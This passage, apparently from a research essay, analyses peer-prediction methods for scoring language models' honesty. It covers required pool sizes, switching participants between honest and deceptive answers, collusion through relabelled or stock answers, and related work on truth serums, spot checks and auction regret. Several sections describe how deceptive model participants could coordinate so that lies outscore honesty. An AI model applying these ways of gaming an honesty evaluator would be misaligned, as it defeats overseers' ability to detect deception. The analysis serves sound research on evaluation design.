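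$$m,n\;\ge\;16K\,\log\!\left(K+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right),\qquad\text{where } K=\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of priors, honest reporting is an *$\epsilon$-Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. A participant may expect to gain by lying, but by no more than $\epsilon$ in its average score per target. The expected benefit of honesty can therefore fall as low as $-\epsilon$.

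Putting numbers into the condition shows how demanding it is. The table uses $\delta$ = 0.05 throughout.

| Possible answers | $I_0+L_0$ | $\epsilon$ | Participants and experts required, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 5 | 0.5 | 720 |
| Four options | 9.1 | 0.5 | 1,340 |
| Four options | 5 | 0.05 | 8,300 |
| Any text under 1,024 characters | 5 | 0.5 | 795,000 |

The value of 9.1 comes from a case that Qiu and colleagues offer as realistic, in which everyone always gives each of four options a probability of at least 1%. Each of the two constants can then be nearly 4.6. The text in the last row is plain ASCII, an example they use when defining the set of answers. A sum of 5 is surely too low for text of that length, because small differences in log-probability add up over hundreds of tokens. An $\epsilon$ of 0.5 is also generous, since it is ten times the 0.05 that Eli gains from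 honesty.

The main deception experiments used between 2 and 16 participants, and the largest group of experts had 6. Theorem 2 gives only a sufficient condition, so honesty may well be beneficial in groups much smaller than the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't give a reason to expect this.

The condition may also be misprinted. In the proof, Qiu and colleagues refer to a term in it that contains $\epsilon^2$:

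$$\frac{16L_0}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{L_0}{\epsilon^2}+\frac1\delta\right)$$

The theorem omits this term, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average, and it usually requires a sample size proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The omission matters when $\epsilon$ is small. If $L_0$ is 2.5, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the missing term from about 540 to about 111,000, while the printed condition rises only from 720 to 8,300. Until someone corrects the statement or the proof, the theorem supports the general idea that large, varied pools help, but not a particular pool size.

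The theorem also assumes that experts and participants come from the same population, whereas Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose experts much weaker than the participants. It applies to a variant of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. In their experiments with several experts, Qiu and colleagues instead added up weighted log-probabilities, which is closer to the original algorithm. The two versions are identical with a single expert but can differ with more. Suppose two experts both give the target's answer a probability of 0.60 after an honest report, but after a lie one gives it 0.10 and the other 0.001. Averaging their separate benefits gives 4.09, while averaging their probabilities first gives 2.47, because the second expert's tiny probability then has less effect on the result.

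### Turning deceptive and turning honest

In a group that contains both honest and deceptive participants, the comparison can change either one honest participant to deceptive (a *switch to deception*) or one deceptive participant to honest (a *switch to honesty*). In both cases, nobody else changes, and the benefit is the score for the honest answer minus the score for the deceptive one.

Qiu and colleagues describe a switch to deception in the caption to their chart of groups of four, and a switch to honesty in the text of their appendix. The two switches are not interchangeable, because a participant is never its own target. An honest participant therefore faces one more deceptive target and one fewer honest target than a deceptive participant in the same group.

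| Liars in a group of four | Targets in a switch to deception | Targets in a switch to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 honest | – |
| 1 | 2 honest, 1 deceptive | 3 honest |
| 2 | 1 honest, 2 deceptive | 2 honest, 1 deceptive |
| 3 | 3 deceptive | 1 honest, 2 deceptive |
| 4 | – | 3 deceptive |

The choice can reverse the sign of the benefit. Suppose Dana is in a group of four, two of whom are liars, and the other three participants are each right 90% of the time. Liars report the opposite of what they believe, and the expert takes every answer at face value. Honesty raises Dana's score by 1.31 for each honest target and lowers it by 1.31 for each deceptive one. The benefit of honesty is therefore −1.31 if she is honest, because she faces one honest target and two liars, and +1.31 if she is a liar, because she faces two honest targets and one liar. Real lies are less uniform, so the contrast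 should be weaker in practice.

The table also shows when Theorem 1 applies. If a group has exactly one liar, only the liar's switch to honesty meets the condition that everyone else is honest, because an honest member still has a liar among her targets.

When the participants are copies of one model, switching an honest participant to deception in a group with one liar compares the same two groups as switching a liar to honesty in a group with two liars. Each result should therefore include both the direction of the switch and the number of liars before it.

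### Choices that change the result

The formula leaves several practical matters open, and some of them can change the answer a great deal.

When a participant is paired with itself, as both source and target, its raw score rewards it for writing something the expert would not have predicted. These rounds are a bigger problem in a counterfactual comparison, because the expert's unaided forecast may no longer cancel. Suppose that forecast gives the tokens of an answer a geometric mean probability of 0.5, and that the expert can predict an answer almost perfectly after reading it. A 400-token honest answer then earns about 277 points from predicting itself, and a 440-token lie earns about 305. Honesty appears to lower the score by 28 points, but only because the lie is longer. If the target's copy stays honest while the source's changes, the error instead favours honesty, by up to 277 points.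 A counterfactual comparison should therefore use the variant algorithm, which leaves these rounds out.

**The source's earlier answers.** When Alice's current answer changes from honest to deceptive, her answers to the three earlier questions in the expert's prompt can stay honest or become deceptive too. If they stay honest, the expert has reason to trust her, and the comparison measures the penalty for a single unexpected lie. If they also become deceptive, the expert may adjust its predictions because Alice and Bob keep disagreeing.

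In Dana's case, with honest targets, the benefit is 1.31 if the expert treats her lie as true. If the expert has learned to ignore her, her lie scores zero and the benefit falls to 0.29. If it has learned to reverse everything she says, the benefit is zero. Reversing a lie is much harder when answers are long texts with many ways to be wrong, but an expert could still learn to give less weight to a source whose answers often disagree with the target.

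Theorem 1 matches the version in which only the current answer changes, because the expert in its proof still treats the report as honest. The other version is closer to evaluating a model that always lies. It isn't clear from Qiu and colleagues' description of their prompts which version they used for the counterfactual results, so anyone reproducing those results would need to check the code they released on GitHub.

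If the program randomly picks different earlier questions for the two scores, the unaided forecasts will differ and won't cancel exactly. The participants' answers are random too, because Qiu and colleagues generated them at temperature 1.0, where a model samples each token according to its probabilities. Rerunning the whole group would change everyone's answers, so the other participants' answers have to be saved and reused. A participant's honest answer and lie are also single samples, so the benefit on one question depends partly on which ones the model happened to write. It is therefore better to average over many questions.

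If a model removes caveats from the deceptive answer, it should also remove them from the honest one. Otherwise, part of the measured benefit of honesty may come from the editing.

Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, long target answers tend to have more influence on the total. If the honest answer makes each token 2% likelier than the lie does, a 400-token target answer adds about 8 to the benefit and a 100-token one adds about 2. Dividing by length to correct for this breaks the guarantee in Theorem 1. Suppose the target is equally likely to give a particular 100-token answer or a particular 400-token answer, and the expert knows this after hearing from an honest source. A lie that makes the expert expect the short answer with probability 0.60 lowers the source's score by 0.02 on average. But the same lie raises the average per-token score by about 0.0006, because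 the short answer's log-probability now counts four times as much as the long one's. An evaluator can still report a per-token figure, but only as a description.

### What it costs

Each participant has to write two answers per question instead of one, so a group of $n$ writes $2n$ answers. The expert must also make twice as many informed forecasts, one for the honest answer and one for the deceptive answer in every pairing. It can skip the unaided forecasts because they cancel.

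With four participants and one expert, calculating the raw scores takes 12 informed forecasts and 4 unaided ones per question, if the program makes one unaided forecast per target and reuses it. Calculating the counterfactual benefit for all four participants takes 24 informed forecasts, 50% more than the raw scores' total of 16. With only two participants, both methods take four forecasts.

Qiu and colleagues report that a run on about 37,000 questions, with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, takes 20 to 80 hours on one A100 graphics processor. A comparable LLM-as-a-judge evaluation of a single model takes 10 to 30 hours. They don't separate the time spent writing answers from the time spent scoring them. Even if both took twice as long in the counterfactual version, the run would take 40 to 160 hours, which a small research group could manage.

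## Does honesty still pay when most participants lie?

In theory, a participant benefits from being honest if everyone else is honest. To see what happens when others lie, Qiu and colleagues ran groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive. They scored the groups with two experts, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a SmolLM model with 360 million.

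| Liars in the group of four | Raw scores, 7B expert | Raw scores, 360M expert | Counterfactual benefit, 360M expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favour honesty | Favour honesty | Favours honesty |
| 2 | Favour deception | Favour honesty | Favours honesty |
| 3 | Favour deception | Mixed | Favours honesty |

With the larger expert, liars scored worse than honest participants only while liars were in the minority. Once half the group was lying, a high score became evidence of deception. With the smaller expert, raw scores still predicted honesty until there were three liars, when they no longer had a consistent relation to honesty. The counterfactual benefit favoured honesty in all three groups, but only "in aggregate", so there may be exceptions.

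There is no counterfactual result for the 7-billion-parameter expert in these groups, the case where raw scores failed worst. Another chart gives counterfactual results for experts of up to 7 billion parameters, but it varies the expert's size, not the number of liars. The counterfactual benefit did well with an expert whose raw scores also did fairly well, but nobody has shown whether it would work with the 7-billion-parameter expert in these groups. The two experts also come from different model families, so size may not explain why their raw scores performed differently.

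The Mistral expert does not always fail when half the participants lie. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, it gave the honest copy the higher score on 53% to 67% of questions, depending on the model. However, those participants were not Llama models, and the honest copy could score higher on most questions but still have the lower average if it got a few very bad scores.

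### Honesty pays while the truth is the commonest answer

A simple model, which is not from the paper, shows what we should expect. Every participant knows the right answer to a question with $K$ options. Honest participants report it, and each liar picks one of the wrong options at random. The expert takes all reports as honest, so it gives the source's answer a high probability $p$ of being the target's answer too, and divides the rest equally among the other options. A source whose answer matches the target's then scores more than one whose answer doesn't, by

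$$w=\log\frac{p\,(K-1)}{1-p}$$

If the target is honest, the truth always matches and a lie never does, so honesty gains $w$. If the target is a liar, the truth never matches, but a lie matches by luck with probability $1/(K-1)$. Honesty then loses $w/(K-1)$ on average. With $h$ honest targets and $l$ lying ones, the expected benefit of honesty is

$$B=w\left(h-\frac{l}{K-1}\right)$$

The next table gives the results for a group of four, in multiples of $w$. The raw gap is an honest participant's score minus a liar's score in the same run, assuming the unaided forecast treats all options alike.

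| Options | Liars | Switch to deception | Switch to honesty | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.67 | +3 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.33 | +1.67 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | +0.33 | −0.67 |

Holding everyone else's answers fixed does not by itself protect against a lying majority. With two options and three liars, comparing honesty with a switch to deception makes honesty look even worse than the raw scores do, because all of the one honest participant's targets are liars.

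The benefit of honesty is positive exactly when more than one in $K$ of the targets is honest, which means the truth is more common among their answers than any particular falsehood. With ten options and lies scattered across the wrong ones, the benefit would be positive even if 80% of the targets were lying.

This advantage disappears if the liars all choose the same falsehood. Honesty then has an advantage only when most targets are honest, however many answer options there are. Liars might choose the same falsehood without colluding, since copies of one model with the same instructions may well pick the same wrong answer as the most convincing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that even different models often make the same honest mistake.

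### Where the experiments depart from the model

Let $c$ be the probability that two liars choose the same wrong answer. The benefit of honesty becomes $w(h-cl)$, and the raw gap in a group of four with $L$ liars becomes $w[(3-L)-c(L-1)]$.

With two liars, the raw gap is $w(1-c)$, which can't be negative. But the scores with the 7-billion-parameter expert favoured deception. With three liars, the benefit of honesty, measured by switching an honest participant to deception, is $-3cw$, which can't be positive. But the scores with the 360-million-parameter expert favoured honesty. The two results differ from the model's predictions in opposite directions, so something other than the participants' conclusions must affect the scores.

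For the larger expert, the cause may be style. All the liars had instructions to be extremely convincing, so their answers may resemble each other in ways that honest answers don't. One liar's answer would then help the expert predict another's wording, even if the two defended different falsehoods. This is a guess, and one way to check it would be to paraphrase all the answers before scoring them.

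For the smaller expert, the most likely explanation is that lies contain some of the truth. A participant told to deceive sometimes gives the right answer anyway. In the model with four options, a participant benefits from honesty even against three liars if each liar gives the right answer more than a quarter of the time. Even when a lie succeeds, parts of it can be true. A false solution to a geometry problem usually still restates the problem and uses many of the right formulas, and an honest solution may help to predict both.

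Even a tiny effect could decide the result. Suppose the source's honest answer makes each token of a lying target's 400-token answer 0.5% more likely than the source's lie would. This adds about 2.0 to the benefit of honesty. If the expert assigns a probability of 0.86 to a match on a yes/no question, as it did for Dana, honesty can lose at most 1.82 on the conclusion.

An expert might also learn how the target lies. If Bob disagreed with Alice on all three earlier questions in the prompt, the expert can use an honest answer from Alice to guess what Bob won't say. But a model with 7 billion parameters should be better at detecting this pattern than one with 360 million, and only the larger expert's raw scores favoured the liars.

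The explanation for the positive benefit depends on which switch Qiu and colleagues used. If it was the switch to deception, as the chart's caption indicates, all three targets in the hardest group were liars. If the program instead turned a liar honest, one of the three targets was honest, and scattered lies would be enough to explain the benefit, as the +0.33 in the table shows. The released code should settle this.

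### Lying together

Theorem 1 doesn't cover cases where several participants change their answers together, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as a limitation. They suggest aiming for guarantees like those of Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets a computer system keep working when some of its parts fail or send false messages.

Participants can lie together without lowering their scores by *relabelling* their answers. For example, if they all swap "yes" and "no" and the experts know about it, everyone's score stays the same. If the two options are equally likely, the experts don't need to know, because the participants agree exactly as often as they would if they were honest. In the simple model, if all four participants lie about a yes/no question, they all match, and anyone who switches to honesty alone loses $3w$.

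Stock answers can score higher than honest ones if the expert is naive. Suppose each participant is right about 90% of yes/no questions, so two honest participants agree 82% of the time. A naive expert expects this rate of agreement and gives a source 0.49 for a match and −1.02 for a mismatch, so honest participants average 0.22. If everyone says "yes" to every question, every pair matches and everyone scores 0.49.

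The advantage disappears if the expert detects the habit and predicts "yes" unaided. The unaided prompt makes this easier because it includes three of the target's earlier answers. If three earlier "yes" answers raise the expert's unaided probability of another "yes" to 0.95, no source can score more than ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. A subtler pattern would be harder to detect from only three examples.

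Qiu and colleagues also state in Theorem 1 that honesty gives every agent its highest payoff in any equilibrium. This is true of participants but not of experts. An expert's own score is the sum of its two log-probabilities, so it does best when the targets are completely predictable. Adding the source's and expert's scores for one target gives

$$\big[\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t)\big]+\big[\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)+\log\Pr(A_t)\big]=2\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)$$

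The total can't exceed zero, and stock answers reach zero because they can be predicted with certainty. The original mechanism, which Qiu and colleagues adapted, multiplies the source's unaided term by 3. This makes the total twice the raw score, so it rewards information instead of predictability. They dropped the coefficient to make the scores more stable, and acknowledge that this gives up "welfare dominance", a guarantee about the group's total payoff. The change doesn't affect their experiments, since they didn't train the experts, but it would matter if someone trained experts and participants together to maximise their combined score.

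### What people did when peer prediction paid them

Uninformative equilibria are a problem in practice as well as in theory. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested a peer prediction method on nearly 2,000 online workers. In the game, several children visit a house on Halloween, and each secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears. One type of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and another 70%, and the children don't know which type they are visiting. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got, and pays them based on their own claim and the other children's. Players could see the payment table and a summary of everyone's past claims, but they couldn't talk to each other.

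Each group played 20 or 30 rounds under one of four payment rules. Honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended on uninformative claims | Games that ended with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46%, all "M&M's" | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
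| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three claims against one | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2%, all "M&M's" | None |

Under the second rule, both uniform claims paid the same, so players needed some way to choose between them. They chose gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of the sweets). Some said afterwards that they had done this deliberately.

The last two rules removed the reward for making the same claim, and players mostly stopped doing it, but they didn't become honest. Under the third rule, more than half made claims almost at random. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, a 2016 paper, also proposes punishing groups whose members all give the same answer. The results for the fourth rule suggest that this punishment may stop uniform answers without producing honest ones.

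In a fifth version, players received a flat $0.90 per round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15 to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, concludes that peer prediction made matters worse by encouraging people to coordinate. But the players on flat pay played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the payment rule wasn't the only difference. Honesty also took no effort in this game, because players only had to repeat what they had seen. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method may suit cases where honesty takes much more effort than acting strategically.

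Free text may be harder to collude on. Shnayder and colleagues mention a different experiment in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, and note that its participants had many possible answers to choose from. Unlike the Halloween players, language models in a single evaluation can't learn from their scores, though they could if they were trained on them. In the training experiment by Qiu and colleagues, only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive, so its success provides little evidence about training in a group of liars.

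### Comparing answers across questions

A scoring rule can remove the reward for stock answers by comparing participants' agreement on the same question with their agreement on different questions. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) does this for yes/no questions. A participant gets 1 for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer and 0 otherwise, minus the rate at which the two would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes" to other questions.

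Suppose again that everyone can be right 90% of the time, and that half of the right answers are "yes".

| What everyone does | Agreement on the same question | Agreement expected by chance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they believe | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

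Stock answers now earn nothing, but reversed answers still earn as much as honest ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh call reversing answers unnatural and risky, and don't expect people to do it. That expectation is reasonable for people marking homework, who would have to do the work and then misreport it for no gain, but it is less reassuring when the participants are models instructed to deceive.

They also show that a few trusted participants can break up lazy agreement. If there is any chance that a participant's peer is honest and right more than half the time, answering at random is no longer an equilibrium, because random answers earn zero and honesty earns more on average. A small chance isn't enough to break up a group that reverses its answers, because reversed answers earn 0.32. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of a participant's possible peers is honest and the rest report the opposite of what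 they believe, honesty earns $0.32(2\epsilon-1)$ on average. It beats lying only if more than half of the peers are honest, as in the simple model with two options.

With more than two options, it isn't always right to reward only exact agreement, since one person may answer "joyful" where another answers "happy". The Correlated Agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. It counts answers $i$ and $j$ as agreeing if $P(i,j)>P(i)\,P(j)$, where the probabilities are for what the two participants actually observed. The mechanism is *informed truthful*, which means no combination of strategies earns a higher reward than honesty, and ignoring what one has observed always earns a lower one. Some misreports can still earn as much as honesty. If the designer knows in advance which pairs count as agreeing, two participants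 and three questions are enough for this guarantee.

These designs assume that questions look alike until someone has worked on them. When questions visibly differ, participants can coordinate on a feature such as length. If everyone says "yes" to long questions and "no" to short ones, and half the questions are long, they always agree on the same question but would agree only half the time by chance. Each earns 0.50, more than the 0.32 for honesty. An evaluation that mixes 85 subjects gives models many such features. Shnayder and colleagues attribute the general objection to a 2016 paper by Gao and others, who suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth.

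A stronger guarantee is possible if the questions do look alike. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes *dominantly truthful* mechanisms, in which honesty gives the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. One approach pays each participant the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which is the average of their pointwise mutual information. If her peer always reverses his answers, her honest reports will usually disagree with his, but this doesn't lower her payment because regular disagreement is as informative as regular agreement.

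The expected benefit of honesty is then never negative, even in a group of liars. But it can be zero, because a participant who always says the opposite of what she believes reveals as much as she would by being honest, and so scores the same. Inconsistent lies lower her expected score. Suppose there are four equally likely options, everyone knows the right one, and her peer picks a wrong one at random. Her honest reports score 0.29 on average, because each rules out one of the peer's four possible answers. If she also picks wrong options at random, she averages only 0.02.

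## How have others measured the gain from honest reporting?

Well before anyone did this with language models, researchers compared people's payoffs with what the same people would have earned from a different report. They have done this for survey answers, peer grades and bids in advertising auctions. The methods differ mainly in which alternative report they consider, which affects how much we can conclude from a positive result.

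### Surveys with made-up items

What people gain from honesty is hard to measure when nobody else knows what they believe. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, addressed this by asking people which brand names, historical figures, scientific terms and similar items they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items, called *foils*, so any claim to recognise one was false, whether it came from vanity, carelessness or honest confusion.

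In the Bayesian truth serum, respondents also estimate how many other people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

$$\log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

which is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted. One respondent barely changes these shares in a large group. The scores for "I recognise this" and "I don't" therefore show roughly what she earned and what she would have earned by answering differently.

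The first experiment had 133 participants and 72 items. In the truth serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants won $25 each, while in the other groups a random third won. Some participants also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The last column below shows the score for not claiming to recognise a foil minus the score for claiming to.

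| Incentives | Foils "recognised" | Score for claiming a foil | Score for not claiming it | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | −0.70 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Payment per item only | 42% | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| Truth serum only | 14% | −0.99 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| Both | 14% | −0.93 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

People in the truth serum groups made fewer false claims, but that might only be because they read in the instructions that honesty scored better and believed it. The last column shows that honesty did score better.

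They would have been wrong in the group whose only incentive was to exaggerate, where false claims scored higher than honest answers even though people claimed fewer than half of the foils. The truth serum rewards answers that are *surprisingly* common, so false claims can outscore honest answers without being in the majority, as long as they are more common than people expect. Weaver and Prelec aren't sure why this happened, but suggest that participants may not have noticed their own exaggeration and so underestimated everyone else's.

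In the second experiment, 117 students saw their payment after each of 60 items. The truth serum groups earned 1.5 times their score in dollars, and some participants also earned 25 cents per item recognised. Weaver and Prelec calculated that someone with both incentives who claimed to recognise everything would have averaged 8 cents per item, gaining 25 cents for the claim and losing 17 cents from the truth serum. Participants with both incentives averaged 35 cents, so claiming to recognise everything would have cost them 27 cents per item, or about $16 over the questionnaire. These participants still claimed to recognise 16% of the foils, so the 35 cents is not quite the payoff for honesty.

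They also seemed to learn from the payments, as their false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the questionnaire. A third experiment, with 27 people, tested this more strictly. Weaver and Prelec didn't explain the payments or ask for honesty, and they reused the final scores from the second experiment, so everyone else's answers were fixed, as they are when we calculate the counterfactual benefit. Participants claimed 19% of the foils overall, but in the last quarter of the questionnaire they claimed fewer than either the truth serum group or the control group in the second experiment. Only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

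The people in the third experiment became more honest as they saw what each answer paid, even though they had no explanation of the method. This partly answers Lehmann's (2024) concern, raised in a review of such methods, that most of them are too complex to explain to research subjects and therefore hard to test.

The truth serum also did better than asking people to sign an oath. When both groups earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised, people who had sworn to tell the truth claimed 52% of the foils, and people paid under the truth serum claimed 21%. In a fifth experiment, Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on donating $4 each to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. With the truth serum, support in the hypothetical vote was 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the method first. Weaver and Prelec conclude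 that the truth serum eliminated the bias in hypothetical votes, but with 114 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a remaining difference of 10 or 20 points. An earlier study by Barrage and Lee found that the truth serum reduced this kind of bias without removing all of it.

Weaver and Prelec also compared participants with each other. In the second experiment, in the group with only the truth serum, people with higher total scores claimed to recognise fewer foils (a correlation of −0.60). So a score can predict honesty across participants, at least when the honest answer to the key questions is the same for everyone. Knowledge matters much less for foils than it did for Dana and Eli, because even an expert should say that she doesn't recognise an invented term. Some false claims were probably still sincere, since more than half of this group claimed to know the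 invented grammatical term "interjunction", which is easy to confuse with "interjection".

### Making one person's reports worse

With peer grades, the worry is often that graders are lazy, and there may be no foils to expose this. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a test that doesn't need an answer key. They replace some of one participant's reports with random noise to simulate less effort, then recalculate her score while leaving everyone else's reports unchanged. They repeat this for many randomly chosen participants and average the drop in score.

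This is very close to the counterfactual benefit. It compares two versions of one participant's reports, and the main difference is that a program makes the worse version. Xu and colleagues then divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is proportional to a quantity called *sensitivity*, which Zhang and Schoenebeck had proposed earlier:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{change in a participant's average score per unit of her own effort}}{\text{standard deviation of her score}}$$

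Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between Dana's benefit and Eli's. Against one honest target, the standard deviation of honest scores is 0.63 for Dana and 0.16 for Eli. Dana's benefit of 1.31 is 25 times Eli's 0.05, but in their own standard deviations the benefits are 2.1 and 0.32, so Dana's is only about six times as large. The standardised figure is more useful for judging whether a benefit will be visible above the noise. An evaluator would need about 4 questions for Dana and 150 for Eli for the average benefit to be two standard errors above zero.

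Xu and colleagues use sensitivity to work out how much people must be paid to motivate them. In their example, two people compete for one prize, and the prize needed to get a given amount of effort from them is inversely proportional to sensitivity, as long as it is also large enough to compensate them for that effort.

Xu and colleagues also prove that sensitivity is linearly related to measurement integrity, which Burrell and Schoenebeck introduced to describe how well scores track the quality of people's reports. Sensitivity concerns changes in one person, while measurement integrity concerns differences between people. In the prize example, the two are equal.

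This theorem does not cover the example of Dana and Eli, in which a liar had the highest raw score even though each of them scored higher by being honest. The theorem requires a very large group of interchangeable people who all make the same effort, so their reports differ in quality only by chance. It also assumes that quality and scores are normally distributed. Dana and Eli are not interchangeable, because she knows much more than he does. If all participants are equally able, there is less reason to prefer the counterfactual benefit to the raw score. The groups of identical models that Qiu and colleagues used are closer to interchangeable than models from different developers would be, although their honest and deceptive members still behave differently.

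### How many answers would one have to check?

Sensitivity is hard to interpret by itself, so Xu and colleagues convert it into the share of tasks one would have to check against the truth to get a score that works equally well. This share is the scoring method's *spot check equivalence*. A value of 0 means the method is no better than paying people at random, and a value of 1 means it is as good as checking every task.

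They tested this in a simulation with 50 participants and 500 tasks. Each participant did 50 tasks, with five participants on each task and four possible answers. Based on error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset, participants who made full effort were right about 75% of the time. Those who made no effort guessed at random.

At an effort level of 0.6, where people are right about 55% of the time, paying for agreement did better than checking 60% of the tasks, and so did a variant that pays more for agreeing on rare answers. Three methods with stronger theoretical guarantees, including the Correlated Agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues, did slightly worse than checking 50% of the tasks. These three methods have to estimate how two people's answers are related, and they improved when each participant did more tasks, whereas paying for agreement did not.

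But everyone in this simulation reported honestly, and only their effort varied. Paying for agreement did well there even though it is one of the easiest rules to exploit, so a score can respond strongly to one kind of bad report and still reward another kind.

All the methods did worse when everyone made little effort, because each person's score then depended on noisy reports from the others. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, found a similar problem in real data. They simulated several scoring methods on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform, and measured how much a grader would gain by making an effort. The gain was fairly low under every method because graders often disagreed.

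A simple calculation shows how quickly disagreement reduces the gain. Take yes/no questions where half the answers are "yes", and pay people for agreeing with a peer more often than chance. A grader who is right with probability $a$, paired with a peer who is right with probability $b$, earns on average

$$2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

A grader who guesses scores zero on average, so the gain from honesty is also the gain from effort. It is 0.32 if the grader and the target are both right 90% of the time, and 0.08 if both are right 70% of the time. A small gain can therefore mean that the targets are unreliable rather than that the grader had little to contribute.

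Shnayder and Parkes also looked at what happens when graders coordinate on signals that carry little information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had started a debate about this in the same year by claiming that peer prediction "makes things worse". They compared checking some answers against the truth with and without peer prediction, and found that adding peer prediction never reduced the checking needed.

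Xu and colleagues reply that this result follows from the assumptions. Gao and her co-authors assumed that graders who make no effort all see the same thing, so they agree perfectly and earn the maximum. They also fixed the size of the payments, although a designer could check fewer answers and pay more for each. Xu and colleagues are right that the result is much less general than the paper's title suggests, but they concede that the central worry is realistic. A student can judge an essay's formatting with little effort, and someone labelling a language model's answers can more easily judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

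Their own test would not detect this problem, because it replaces only one person's reports with random noise. It measures what she loses by guessing while everyone else works, not what the whole group could gain by grading the formatting. The counterfactual benefit has the same limitation, since it too changes only one participant at a time.

### Regret: searching for the best lie

Random noise and claiming to recognise everything are both specific ways to misreport, and a participant might find a better one. Researchers on auctions deal with this by measuring *regret*, the best payoff a bidder could have got from any misreport minus the payoff from honesty. If $U(h)$ is the payoff from the honest report and $U(d)$ the payoff from another report $d$, then

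$$R=\max_d U(d)-U(h)$$

The maximum includes the honest report itself, so regret is never negative. It is zero if no lie would have done better.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $10 and the highest rival bid is $6. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays her own bid.

| Bid | Result | Payoff | Honest payoff minus this payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (honest) | Wins, pays $10 | $0 | – |
| $12 | Wins, pays $12 | −$2 | $2 |
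| $5 | Loses | $0 | $0 |
| $6.01 | Wins, pays $6.01 | $3.99 | −$3.99 |

The bidder's regret is almost $4, because a bid just above $6 would have won at a much lower price. Someone who tested only the $12 bid would miss this and conclude that bidding honestly is better, while someone who tested only the $5 bid would conclude that it makes no difference. In a *second-price auction*, where the winner pays the highest rival bid, she would pay $6 whether she bid $10, $12 or $6.01, and her regret would be zero.

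The counterfactual benefit is the last column of this table for one chosen lie. If $B(d)$ is the benefit of honesty over the lie $d$, then

$$R=-\min_d B(d)\;\ge\;-B(d)$$

A negative benefit therefore means that regret is at least that large, but a positive benefit doesn't limit regret, because the participant may have a better lie that nobody tried. The 8 cents that Weaver and Prelec calculated for someone who claimed to recognise everything doesn't limit regret either, since a person who claimed only the unfamiliar items that sounded real might have earned more.

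In peer prediction, measured regret depends on whether the lie is chosen before or after seeing the target's answer. In a second-price auction, honesty is best whatever the rivals bid, so it is fair to look for a better bid after seeing theirs. Peer prediction guarantees only that honesty is best on average. Dana disagrees with an honest target on 14% of questions, and each time she would have earned 1.82 more by lying. If we choose the best answer to each question after seeing the target's, her regret is 0.25 per question, even though honesty is her best policy. To test whether honesty is best on average, we have to choose a rule for lying before seeing the targets' answers and then apply it to every question.

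With four options, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules that assign a fixed report to each private answer, including the honest rule, and the number grows quickly as options are added. With free text, nobody could try them all. A search would have to use a limited set of lies, such as those a model writes under a few dozen different prompts, so it would find only a lower limit for the true regret. Picking the lie with the highest average score also exaggerates how good the best lie is when the averages are noisy, so one should choose the lie on one set of questions and measure it on another.

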